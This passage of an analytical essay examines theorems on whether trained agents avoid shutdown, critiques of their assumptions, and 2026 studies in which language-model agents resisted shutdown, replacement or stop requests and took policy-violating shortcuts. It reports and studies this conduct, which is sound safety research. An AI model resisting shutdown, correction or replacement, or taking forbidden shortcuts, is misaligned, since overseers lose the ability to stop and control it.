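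The step from the game to real training is even more speculative. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli wrote that trained agents were not dangerous at the time because they could not learn the complex sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. They suggest that a highly capable agent may come to pursue goals it represents internally, and that different rewards would instil different goals. If so, they expect advanced training to produce power-seeking agents under most reward settings.

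This is harder to establish because, as they note in a footnote, reward changes a network during training but does not ensure that the trained agent will pursue reward in new situations. Exchanging two reward weights might then leave the agent's internal goal unchanged, or change it in a way that does not correspond to the exchange. We know exactly what the exchange does to the goal of a planner in the temple, but we would need experiments to find out what it does to the goal of a trained network.

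## Meeting a shutdown choice that training never covered

So far the counts have included every permutation of a goal, or every permutation that designers might set. Training rules out more of these goals, because an agent with them would have behaved differently during training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask how many of the remaining goals favour avoiding shutdown when the agent first faces that choice after training.

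A goal is training-compatible if it makes the trained agent's action optimal in every state the agent visited during training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both training-compatible. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent received correct feedback throughout training, but in a new situation it competently pursues a goal that nobody intended.

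Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent learns some training-compatible goal, which may not be the one its designers rewarded. They treat all such goals as equally likely.

### Swapping rewards outside the training data

The agent now faces a state it never visited in training, and every state it can reach from there is also new to it. One action leads with certainty to a shutdown state, and the others lead elsewhere. No state has a negative reward. If the agent shuts down, it collects the shutdown state's reward once and receives no further reward.

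A state is recurrent if some policy is certain to return the agent to it. Krakovna and Kramar add up the agent's visits to such a state, counting a visit on the first step after the choice as 1, on the second as γ, on the third as γ², and so on. This visit count grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and the proof requires it to be greater than 1.

Take a recurrent state that the agent can enter at once and never leave. At γ = 0.9 its visit count is 10. If shutdown is worth 20 and this state is worth 1 per visit, shutdown is better by 20 to 10. Swap the two rewards, and surviving is better by 200 to 1. The same thing happens whenever shutdown is optimal. Its reward must then be higher than the recurrent state's, since one payment beats several, and after the swap the agent can collect the higher reward several times over. (The exception is a goal that gives zero to everything the agent can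 still reach. It is indifferent, and swapping zeros changes nothing.)

Neither state appeared in training, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the swapped goal is also training-compatible. With n recurrent states there are n swaps, each moving the high reward to a different state. Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem then implies that, in each orbit, at least n times as many compatible goals favour survival as favour shutdown. Excluding ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals in each orbit favour survival, or at least 90% for n = 9.

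Some orbits have exactly this share. For example, if only one of the ten states has a reward, one permutation in ten puts that reward on shutdown. The share is higher in other orbits. If the ten rewards are the numbers from 1 to 10 and γ is 0.99, every permutation favours survival, because the best surviving state gives a reward of at least 9 per step, or at least 900 in total, while shutdown gives at most 10.

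The number of states that count depends on the discount rate. The two-room environment shows this if we treat its start as the new situation and assume that the agent saw none of its states in training. The agent reaches either room on its second step and, as before, can be in L2 only on every other step.

| Discount rate | Recurrent states with a visit count above 1 | Guaranteed share avoiding shutdown |
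|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or below | None | No guarantee |
| Above 0.5, up to about 0.62 | L1, R1, R2 | 3/4 |
| Above about 0.62 | L1, L2, R1, R2 | 4/5 |

For average reward, Turner and Tadepalli's result guarantees only 3/4 in this environment because L2 does not count as a place to settle. Krakovna and Kramar can include L2 because they compare it with a shutdown reward that the agent receives only once.

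### One payment or a payment at every step

If shutdown gives a reward of 5 once and survival gives a reward of 1 per step forever, then survival is worth 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. That is 4 at γ = 0.75, 5 at γ = 0.8 and 10 at γ = 0.9, so the agent shuts down if γ is below 0.8 and survives if it is above.

Under Turner and colleagues' convention, which the fork also followed, the agent receives the shutdown reward at every step. Shutdown is then worth 5/(1 − γ) and the alternative 1/(1 − γ), so shutdown is better at every discount rate. A far-sighted agent makes opposite choices under the two conventions, even though the environment and the two rewards are the same.

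The one-off reward also explains how Krakovna and Kramar get a result about shutdown at ordinary discount rates, when Turner and colleagues proved theirs only for average reward. If shutdown gave its reward at every step, some of the swaps would no longer make the agent avoid shutdown. For example, if shutdown has reward 10, L2 has 8 and every other state has 0, an agent that survives can average 4 by visiting L2 on alternate steps, so it shuts down. After the swap, surviving can average 5, but shutdown gives 8, so the agent still shuts down.

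The right convention depends on what the agent's goal is about. Training software usually ends an episode at a terminal state and gives no reward afterwards, and an agent that cares about its own score may treat shutdown the same way. But if an agent wants a bridge to stay up, its goal is met every day the bridge stands, whether or not the agent is running. Counting the reward for shutdown only once then badly understates its value, because the reward should continue for as long as the bridge lasts without the agent's help.

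A designer could also try to give the agent no preference about how long it runs. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small gridworlds to have preferences only between histories of the same length and to choose among the available lengths at random. In one of his examples, the game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five, which gives the agent time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, while an agent trained this way presses it about half the time. Krakovna and Kramar's swap would not make such an agent favour survival, because moving a reward from a short history to a long one gives it no reason to prefer the long one. Thorstad objects that the agent would still choose at random if the longer game offered a thousand coins, whereas designers often want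 an agent to keep working when more time would let it do more good.

### Where zero lies

Krakovna and Kramar list non-negative rewards among their simplifying assumptions, and much of their argument depends on it. An agent with γ = 0.9 that gets −1 for every step it survives and 0 for shutdown will shut down, because surviving forever is worth −10. The table shows what happens when a designer adds 2 to some or all of the rewards.

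| Change | Surviving for ever | Shutdown | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | 0 | Shutdown |
| Add 2 to survival only | 10 | 0 | Survival |
| Add 2 everywhere, shutdown pays at every step | 10 | 20 | Shutdown |
| Add 2 everywhere, shutdown pays once | 10 | 2 | Survival |

Adding 2 to the reward in every state doesn't affect the choice between survival and shutdown if the agent keeps receiving reward after shutdown, since both options gain 20. If the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, the change favors survival, which gains 20 while shutdown gains 2.

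The ten-state example also reverses if the rewards are −1 to −10 instead of 1 to 10. Every permutation then favours shutdown at γ = 0.99, because surviving brings a total penalty of at least 100 and shutting down brings at most 10. Designers commonly use such penalties to make an agent finish quickly. In a grid where each step has a penalty of 1 and the task ends ten steps away, an agent that goes to a shutdown button two steps away receives a total penalty of 2 instead of 10.

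Negative rewards do not always remove the incentive to avoid shutdown, though. Suppose the rewards of shutdown and the nine other states are drawn independently between −1 and 1. A sufficiently far-sighted agent then survives if any of the nine is positive, which has probability 511/512. The incentive reverses when all the rewards of survival are negative, as they are under a penalty per step. So when rewards can have either sign, whether most goals favour survival depends on which goals are counted. Most goals drawn in this way do, but the orbits with only negative rewards all favour shutdown.

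Training may not determine the sign of the rewards either. If every training episode has the same length and none includes shutdown, a goal that gives 2 for one activity and 1 for another produces the same behaviour as a goal that gives −1 and −2, so both are training-compatible. When the agent is later offered a shutdown worth 0, the first goal favours survival and the second favours shutdown. The assumption of non-negative rewards therefore goes beyond what this kind of training determines.

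In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found a similar dependence in AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the probabilities add up to 0.95, for example, the agent gives itself a 5% chance of having no next observation. They prove that an agent that maximises expected reward behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0, even if nobody writes that reward into the model.

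They then consider an agent that knows its true environment and always has some option whose value is not zero. This agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death if its rewards are never negative, and takes such an action whenever one is available if its rewards are always negative. Death has a value of 0, so it is the worst outcome when rewards are between 0 and 1 and the best when they are between −1 and 0. Shifting the range changes the rewards of living but leaves death at 0, as in the second row of the table.

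Martin and colleagues suggest that this could serve as a safety device, because an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it could. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that giving it a relatively safe way to die would be a significant design problem. I think the device also does nothing to make the agent careful before then, and the agent may need to gain power to get the means to die. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses the same interpretation of death and allows such agents a wider class of utility functions than sums of rewards, which should let a designer choose the value of an early end.

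Death also creates a problem for learning, since an agent can never observe that it has died. Suppose an agent starts out giving even odds to its environment being safe or carrying a 10% chance of death at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of only about 11%, even if that hypothesis is true. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually takes goes to zero, even when the real danger stays the same. This doesn't extend to actions the agent has never tried, so an agent that has always kept away from a cliff can go on believing that a jump would kill it. But an agent that has survived for years beside an off switch that nobody pressed might come to think the switch harmless, and would then have little reason to disable it, whatever the sign of its rewards.

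### Extra rewards that leave the choice alone

Designers often add rewards during training to guide an agent towards its task, a practice known as reward shaping. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that must reach a goal worth 100, where each step costs 1. If a designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step away from it, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1. Without discounting, an agent can do better by repeating this forever than by finishing. Klassen quotes a report of a real experiment in which the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The bonus gave the agent a reason to avoid the terminal state, although nothing in the environment had changed.

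The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each move from s to s′ adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When the discounted rewards are summed over a sequence of moves, all the potentials between the first and last states cancel. After T moves, the extra reward is γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The first term vanishes as T grows, so every policy gains or loses the same amount, and the same policies remain optimal. In the bicycle example, a step away from the goal would now lose an extra 3, and going forward and back would lose 2, as it did before the bonus.

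This holds for every reward function. If we add the same shaping to every goal in a list, each goal favours survival or shutdown exactly as before, so the share of goals favouring each cannot change. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of reward added to transitions can change the optimal policy in some MDP.

Adding 2 everywhere is a special case of potential-based shaping. At γ = 0.9, if every state, including shutdown, has a potential of −20, each move earns a bonus of 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2. If the designer instead sets the potential of shutdown to 0, the move into shutdown has to earn a bonus of 0 + 20 = 20. This single bonus makes up for the ones the agent will miss after shutdown, so the designer can add 2 per step for continuing to run without changing whether the agent prefers shutdown. Surviving is then worth 10 and shutdown 20, so shutdown is still better by 10, as it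 was before anyone added a bonus.

Episodes that can end in different final states need the same care. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that the final state's potential is then left over and can change which policy is best. Suppose an undiscounted episode ends either in shutdown, worth 10, or in a finished task, worth 8. If the finished task has a potential of 5 and shutdown has 0, the totals become 13 for the task and 10 for shutdown (ignoring the starting potential, which affects both equally), and the agent no longer shuts down. The usual solution is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives this solution. The problem does not arise under Turner and colleagues' convention if the shaping continues in the final state, because it then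 deducts (1 − γ)Φ at every later step, and the discounted deductions add up to exactly the potential that the agent gained on arrival.

Shaping the training reward also leaves the set of training-compatible goals unchanged, as long as the agent visits the same states and ends up behaving the same way, because the definition refers only to that behaviour. Shaping may still affect which of those goals the agent learns. For example, an agent that received a bonus for progress might come to value progress. Assuming that all compatible goals are equally likely excludes this effect.

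### When the new situation connects to the old one

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. If it could, its behavior in training would constrain the rewards that matter for the new choice.

Imagine that in training the agent always passed through a waiting room, where it could have stayed, and settled in a workshop. A compatible goal must then reward the workshop at least as highly as the waiting room. Now the agent reaches a new state from which it can shut down or go back to the waiting room and on to the workshop. Let the three places have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, with shutdown paying at every step and a far-sighted agent. Only three of the six orders are compatible:

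| Shutdown | Waiting room | Workshop | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shutdown |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survival |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survival |

Swapping the rewards of shutdown and the workshop in the first row gives the second row. We can't swap the rewards of shutdown and the waiting room, because the agent would then have stayed in the waiting room during training. With only one of the two swaps left, the proof guarantees survival under just half of the compatible goals. The agent still survives under two thirds of them, since a three-way exchange of rewards turns the first row into the third. The incentive to survive is therefore unchanged, even though the proof's method no longer works.

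A connection in the other direction does more damage. Krakovna and Kramar treat it as automatic that rearranging the rewards of unvisited states keeps a goal compatible. But an agent may have left a state unvisited because it had something better to do. Suppose that in training the agent could settle in a library or a workshop and always chose the workshop, so it never visited the library. In the new situation, the workshop is out of reach, and the agent can only shut down or settle in the library. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0 for the three places, the compatible goals are those that put the workshop above the library:

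| Shutdown | Library | Workshop | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shutdown |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Shutdown |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survival |

Two thirds now favour shutdown, whether its reward comes once or at every step. The example meets all of Krakovna and Kramar's stated conditions: the library is new to the agent, the agent cannot reach any state it has visited, the rewards are non-negative, and the agent can be as far-sighted as we like. The swap fails because exchanging 10 and 0 in the first row would make the library the best place, so the agent would have gone there in training. The theorem therefore needs a further condition, such as that the agent could not have reached the new states during training. CoinRun meets this condition, since no sequence of moves in a training level leads to a level with the coin in a different place. A robot trained in a building with an unopened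 door may not meet it, since the robot might have been able to open the door during training.

### New states that resemble old ones

States that were out of reach in training may still look familiar. Thorstad rejects Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely, which he calls Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. That person could walk away, steal the snake, kill it or use it to frighten children. Listing the extra options should hardly lower the estimated chance that the person walks away, because experience with other animals and other people's property carries over. If all compatible goals were equally likely, each added option would lower that chance. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft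 is, and that a model which would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

In a model, this means building goals from features, as Turner and Tadepalli did for the items in *Montezuma's Revenge*. We can then no longer freely swap the rewards of two new states if those rewards depend on features that also occurred in training. Suppose the reward for each new state, including shutdown, has an unfamiliar part, drawn independently between 0 and 1, that the agent collects at every step. Shutdown also earns a bonus g because it has a feature that the agent learned to value in training, such as doing what its operators asked.

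| Learned bonus for shutdown | Share favouring shutdown, 9 alternatives | Share favouring shutdown, 99 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 89% | 81% |

Without a learned bonus, the first row gives 1/(n + 1). With one, the share that favours shutdown never falls below g, however many alternatives there are, because shutdown is certain to beat every alternative whenever its own unfamiliar part is above 1 − g. As in Thorstad's snake example, adding options matters little to an agent that has learned something relevant.

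Training could also make the agent less likely to favour shutdown. If the agent learned to value finishing its task, and all nine alternatives to shutdown let it finish, a bonus of 0.2 for each alternative reduces the share that favours shutdown from 10% to about 1%. Resemblance to training can therefore weaken or strengthen the incentive to avoid shutdown, and we can't tell which from the number of recurrent states.

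CoinRun itself is awkward for the assumption of equal chances. Nothing in training fixed the rewards of levels where the coin had moved, so a goal picked evenly from the compatible set could send the agent almost anywhere in them. The agent instead ran to the end of the level, which is what we would expect if it had learned a simple feature of its training levels. A defender could answer that the theorem predicts only whether an agent avoids shutdown, and that a set of goals can agree on this while disagreeing on everything else. That is true, but the predicted probability still comes from treating the goals as equally likely. (There is also a technical problem with infinitely many reward functions, for which "equally likely" has no obvious meaning. Thorstad suggests limiting the rewards to a finite list of values.)

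*The Veto Variable*, which builds on the theorem, describes the result as analytic, not experimental, and accepts that it replaces the idealisation of an optimal agent with another, training-compatibility. Thorstad notes that a conclusion about catastrophe would need two more premises that Krakovna and Kramar do not argue for: that situations like theirs are common, and that the agent's behaviour would be catastrophic in some of them.

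Thorstad takes seriously the concern that present training gives agents little experience of shutdown requests, and he welcomes proposals to add more. But he argues that the theorem provides no evidence for this concern, because its probabilities would be the same however much the agent had learned from similar cases. Adding shutdown requests to training would help to the extent that agents pick out the right feature of them. If every request in training came from the same operator in the same words, obeying shutdown requests and obeying that operator would both be training-compatible, just as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were.

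## Whether one agent would behave the same way across several situations

An agent that learned to obey one operator, rather than shutdown requests in general, would shut down when that operator asked but might resist when anyone else did. We can therefore infer little from one such choice about whether the agent has a drive to survive. The theorems don't settle this either, because they count goals in one situation at a time.

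Bostrom's claim, which Thorstad restates for survival in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, covers a wide range of both goals and situations. Suppose there are five situations, and 90% of goals favour survival in each. Then 90% of goal-situation pairs favour survival, which fits the claim. But fewer than 90% of agents might choose survival in all five situations.

### How far two majorities overlap

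Turner and colleagues point out in a footnote that two majorities need not contain the same goals. They do not work out how much two majorities must overlap, so the calculation below is not theirs.

Take a fixed set of 100 goals, and suppose that 51 favour survival in one situation and 51 in another. At most 49 + 49 = 98 goals fail to favour survival at least once, so at least two favour it both times. There may be only two. In general:

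share favouring survival every time ≥ 1 − (sum of the shares that do not favour it in each situation)

If 3/4 of goals favour survival in each of two situations, at least half favour it in both. If 90% favour it in each of five situations, again only half are guaranteed to favour it in all five. With ten situations at 90%, possibly no goal favours it in all ten. To guarantee that 90% of goals favour survival in all five situations, 98% would have to favour it in each.

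These minimums can occur. Suppose there are ten goals, and a different one favours shutdown in each of five situations. Five goals then favour survival in every situation, and the other five favour it in four of the five. Alternatively, the same goal might favour shutdown in all five situations, while the other nine always favour survival. In both cases, 90% of the goals favour survival in each situation, so we can't tell from these percentages whether half of the agents favour shutdown in one situation each or one agent in ten favours it in all five.

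The theorems also leave out goals that are indifferent to survival, and a goal may be indifferent in one situation but not in another. If ten goals favour or oppose survival in the first situation and a different ten do so in the second, nine goals in each group can favour survival without any goal favouring it in both situations.

### Situations with endings in common

To improve on these minimums, we need to know how the situations are connected. Suppose a far-sighted agent faces two forks, each offering a choice between shutdown and three other endings, and every ending has a different reward. If both forks lead to the same four endings, the agent makes the same choice twice, and it chooses survival both times under 3/4 of the permutations of the rewards.

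Now suppose the forks have only shutdown in common, so the first also leads to A, B and C and the second to D, E and F. Shutdown is best at each fork in 1/4 of the permutations. It is best at both in 1/7, because it must have the highest reward of all seven endings. It is therefore best at least once in 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/7 = 5/14 of the permutations, and survival is best both times in the other 9/14. If the forks have no endings in common and each has its own shutdown state, the two choices are independent, and survival is best both times in 9/16 of the permutations.

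The table gives the share of permutations that favour survival every time, for this example and for five forks that each have nine alternatives to shutdown.

| Endings in common | Two forks, three alternatives each | Five forks, nine alternatives each |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 75% | 90% |
| Only shutdown | 64% | 78% |
| None | 56% | 59% |
| Guaranteed minimum | 50% | 50% |

Whether two situations share an ending depends partly on which differences matter to the agent's goal. For a paperclip maximiser, being switched off in a warehouse is the same ending as being switched off in an office, if the number of paperclips is the same. For an agent that also cares where it stopped, these are two different endings.

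Common endings also affect what we can learn from watching an agent. Suppose it has accepted shutdown at four of the five forks in the last column, and all permutations of its goal were equally likely at the start. If the forks have no endings in common, the chance that it accepts shutdown at the fifth is still 10%. If they have only shutdown in common, the chance is 37/46, or about 80%, because the reward for shutdown is higher than 36 others and so is probably high. If they have every ending in common, it is certain to accept. A test in one situation therefore helps predict what the agent will do in another only to the extent that its goal connects the two.

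### Permuted values and the actual agent

Thorstad objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. His example is an agent in the two-room environment that values shutdown at 3, both states of the left-hand room at 2, both states of the right-hand room at 1, and the start and the doorways at 0. This agent shuts itself down. If shutdown swapped values with a state in either room, the agent would enter that room instead.

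The agent's values can be assigned to the eight states in 1,680 distinct ways. For average reward, 1,210 of these favour survival, 321 favour shutdown and 149 are ties. Thorstad calls facts about arrangements other than the agent's own "motivationally inert", because they don't affect what the agent wants or does.

The other arrangements would matter if the agent could easily have had one of them, and Thorstad tests that idea on himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He denies that he could *easily* have had these values the other way round, though perhaps some people do, and someone might say that he could have too with different parents, genes and upbringing.

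He then adds blackmailing her (value −150) and murdering her (−500). Helping now has the highest value in only 6 of the 24 permutations, and a crime has the highest value in the other 18, the same three-to-one ratio that favored survival in the fork. Helping and robbery were tied when robbery was the only alternative, but adding two more crimes hardly makes Thorstad more likely to commit one.

The example also suggests how an agent could behave consistently across situations. If its values applied to recurring features, as a general objection to robbery does, its choices would agree far more often than if its rewards were independent across situations.

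The example is less convincing as a guide to shutdown. Thorstad supposes that the outcomes in which the agent survives involve grievous harm to humanity, and argues that even imperfect moral learning would then lead a superintelligent agent to prefer shutdown. But many of the outcomes available to an agent that keeps running are harmless. If the agent can either stop now or finish a report, ordinary moral knowledge doesn't count against finishing. The agent needs a more specific reason to stop, such as valuing obedience to its operators.

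### The count as a starting estimate

The best reply to Thorstad is that the count describes an observer's ignorance of the agent's goal, not the agent's psychology. An observer who knows nothing about the goal can use the share of permutations that favour survival as an initial probability that the agent will favour it, then revise that probability after learning about the agent's training. This is consistent with Turner and colleagues, who limit their own expectation to cases without prior information.

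Suppose we start with odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% probability, that an agent favours survival. The agent then passes a test that every agent favouring shutdown would pass, but only one in ten agents favouring survival would. The odds fall to 0.3 to 1, or about 23%. If the test has no bearing on the situation we are worried about, both kinds of agent are equally likely to pass and the estimate stays at 75%.

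This answers the charge of inertness, but Thorstad's list of crimes is still a problem. With 99 alternatives to shutdown instead of three, the odds of favouring survival start at 99 to 1, and the probability is still 91% after the same test. By the same method, our estimate of the probability that Thorstad will commit a crime would rise with every new crime we thought of.

To avoid this, we have to let evidence count against many alternatives at once, as in Thorstad's example of the albino snake. The evidence about him then grows with the list of crimes. Once we model training this way, the starting count influences the result much less. It matters most when training taught the agent nothing relevant, which is the case Krakovna and Kramar's share of n/(n + 1) describes.

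### Turner's reassessment

Turner is now one of the critics of his own theorems. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) says he "misdirected thousands of hours" on proving them because he mistakenly believed that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek to maximise reward. He argues that in the most useful modern methods, reward only controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. In a footnote, he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and names both papers.

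The essay mainly criticises a different counting argument, about "scheming" AI that pretends to be aligned while pursuing other goals. According to that argument, many more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good behaviour, so training will probably produce a schemer. Turner quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's reply that the same reasoning would also imply that neural networks will almost never learn anything general.

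Counting every possible behaviour equally can give wrong predictions about trained networks. Single-digit addition, for example, has 100 problems and 19 possible answers. If a network trains on 80 problems, there are 19²⁰ (about 4 × 10²⁵) ways to answer the other 20, and only one is correct throughout. If we counted these equally, we would expect the network to fail on new problems. Belrose and Pope discuss four-digit addition, where the odds are far worse, yet networks generalise to new problems. Turner concludes that we would need to know how much of the space of network parameters produces each kind of behaviour, and he thinks nobody understands this space well enough to estimate that for future systems.

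The argument applies to the assumption that all training-compatible goals are equally likely, but it does not affect the proofs. It applies directly because those goals, like the functions that fit the 80 sums, agree on the training data and differ elsewhere.

Turner no longer endorses the focus on optimal policies for a reward function. He now says an early critic was right that thinking about such policies at all was misguided, and that not listening was a serious error. But he still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for agents that plan using internally represented goals, such as one that chooses plans by how many diamonds they would produce. He prefers the later paper on retargetability, which he thinks has some chance of applying to realistic training.

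Turner's doubts about scheming apply to language models that receive only light further training after learning to predict text, not to systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously. A commenter asked about training a system for a very long time until it learned to pursue outcomes in many different circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency may well produce agency, though he did not think it would obviously lead to disaster by default.

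His revised position concerns the goals that a network acquires rather than the rewards that programmers write. We can't yet read those goals reliably from a network, but we can put the same network in different situations and observe what it does.

### Language-model agents in altered situations

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. Several research groups tested such agents in 2026 by changing one feature of a situation at a time.

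Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, tested 15 models on 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives the agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or hand its work to a replacement. They counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the change as self-preservation, whatever the reason for it. Self-preservation occurred in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. Rates ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of the scenarios, they also lowered eight pressures one by one.

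*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven computing tasks, each in eight versions. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually against policy. Some shortcuts gained resources and others kept a process running. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs.

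The table shows some of the changes from both experiments. For Zhang and colleagues, it gives the percentage of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome the person needed, and for Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the percentage of runs in which the agent took the shortcut.

| Experiment | Change | Before | After | Counterpart in the theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The agent faces restriction instead of deletion | 24% | 12% | Ending replaced by a state with options |
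| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | The official procedure no longer works | 1.9% | 17.6% | Only one route left to an ending |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | A permitted shortcut becomes useless | 8.1% | 0.5% | Route no longer leads to the ending |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | The task becomes critical | 1.9% | 1.9% | None |

The first change resembles replacing shutdown with a small Dreamland. If a running agent has nine possible endings and deletion is the tenth, 9/10 of the permutations favour avoiding deletion. If a restricted mode with three endings replaces deletion, 9/12 favour avoiding that mode. In the experiment, the rate also fell by 39 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, but it hardly changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents cited their own fate in 3% of episodes, down from 10%, while the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12%.

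The second and third changes fit the idea that agents use a means when it serves their goal. But we don't need to count possible goals to predict this, because the researchers had told the agents their task. Even with the official procedure blocked, agents took the shortcut in only 37 of 210 runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept that such behaviour does not by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis.

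A follow-up with the two Gemini models repeated the three tasks with the highest rates. With the official procedure blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4, as did adding an approved way to report the problem. A formal model could represent the approved report as a new option for the agent. The reminder adds no option, and an optimal agent that already knew the policy would ignore it.

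Zhang and colleagues found another effect that has no counterpart in the theorems. In one version of a scenario, the agent had to carry out the step that would remove or restrict it, and in another, the step would happen unless the agent intervened. Both versions offer the same two endings, so an optimal agent that cared only about endings would choose the same one in each. The tested agents showed self-preservation slightly more often in the second version (35% against 30%), but when they did, they blocked the outcome less than half the time, compared with 82% in the first.

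### One tendency or several

Some evidence suggests that each model has its own steady level of self-preservation. Models with high rates in the 12 controlled scenarios and their variants also tended to have high rates in the other 34, with a rank correlation of 0.74. But the rate varied with the type of decision. It was 69% when agents had to give up access or computing power, and only near the middle of the nine types when they had to accept shutdown.

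Some of this behaviour does not seem to be about survival. When a coding agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes. When the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, the rate was 54%. In another pair of scenarios, a cost cut would remove either the agent or an ordinary tool. Agents resisted the tool's removal at least as often as their own (64% against 51%). A drive to survive would not explain that result, but concern for the task might.

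Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested consistency across different kinds of work. They inserted a request to stop into records of unfinished tasks, using six wordings and ten positions, and gave the agents a way to check that the request was genuine. Over 63,000 tests, seven models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases when repairing software, 3.6% on tasks in a command-line terminal and 1.4% in recorded sessions with developers. The rates for individual models varied more:

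| Model | Software repairs | Terminal tasks | Developer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen appeared safer than DeepSeek on software repairs but less safe in the other two settings. Timing also had opposite effects. Qwen's rate on terminal tasks fell from 21.6% early in the work to 2.9% near the end, largely because it called the request suspicious less often. DeepSeek's rate on software repairs rose from 1.6% to 6.1%.

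Fable 5 looks almost perfectly consistent in the table, but that depended on its ability to verify the request. In an earlier version of the test, where it couldn't do so, it failed to comply in 23.0% of cases on terminal tasks. Continuing may be reasonable when the request could have come from an impostor, so the higher rate isn't clear evidence of a wish to survive.

Under the theorems, most of the six wordings are the same choice, since they all ask the agent to enter the same stopped state. One wording is different because it tells the agent that someone has cancelled the task and nobody will use its work, which removes much of what the agent could achieve by continuing. That wording produced the lowest rate in all three settings. No wording produced the highest rate in every setting.

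A more direct test for a preference for oneself keeps the facts of a decision fixed and changes only whom it affects. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for inconsistency in a model's verdicts on whether an upgrade should go ahead, which should be the same whether or not the model is the system being replaced. According to Zhang and colleagues, models favoured themselves most when the successor was only slightly better. That suggests a bias that a large enough improvement can outweigh, which is weaker than a drive to survive however good the successor is.
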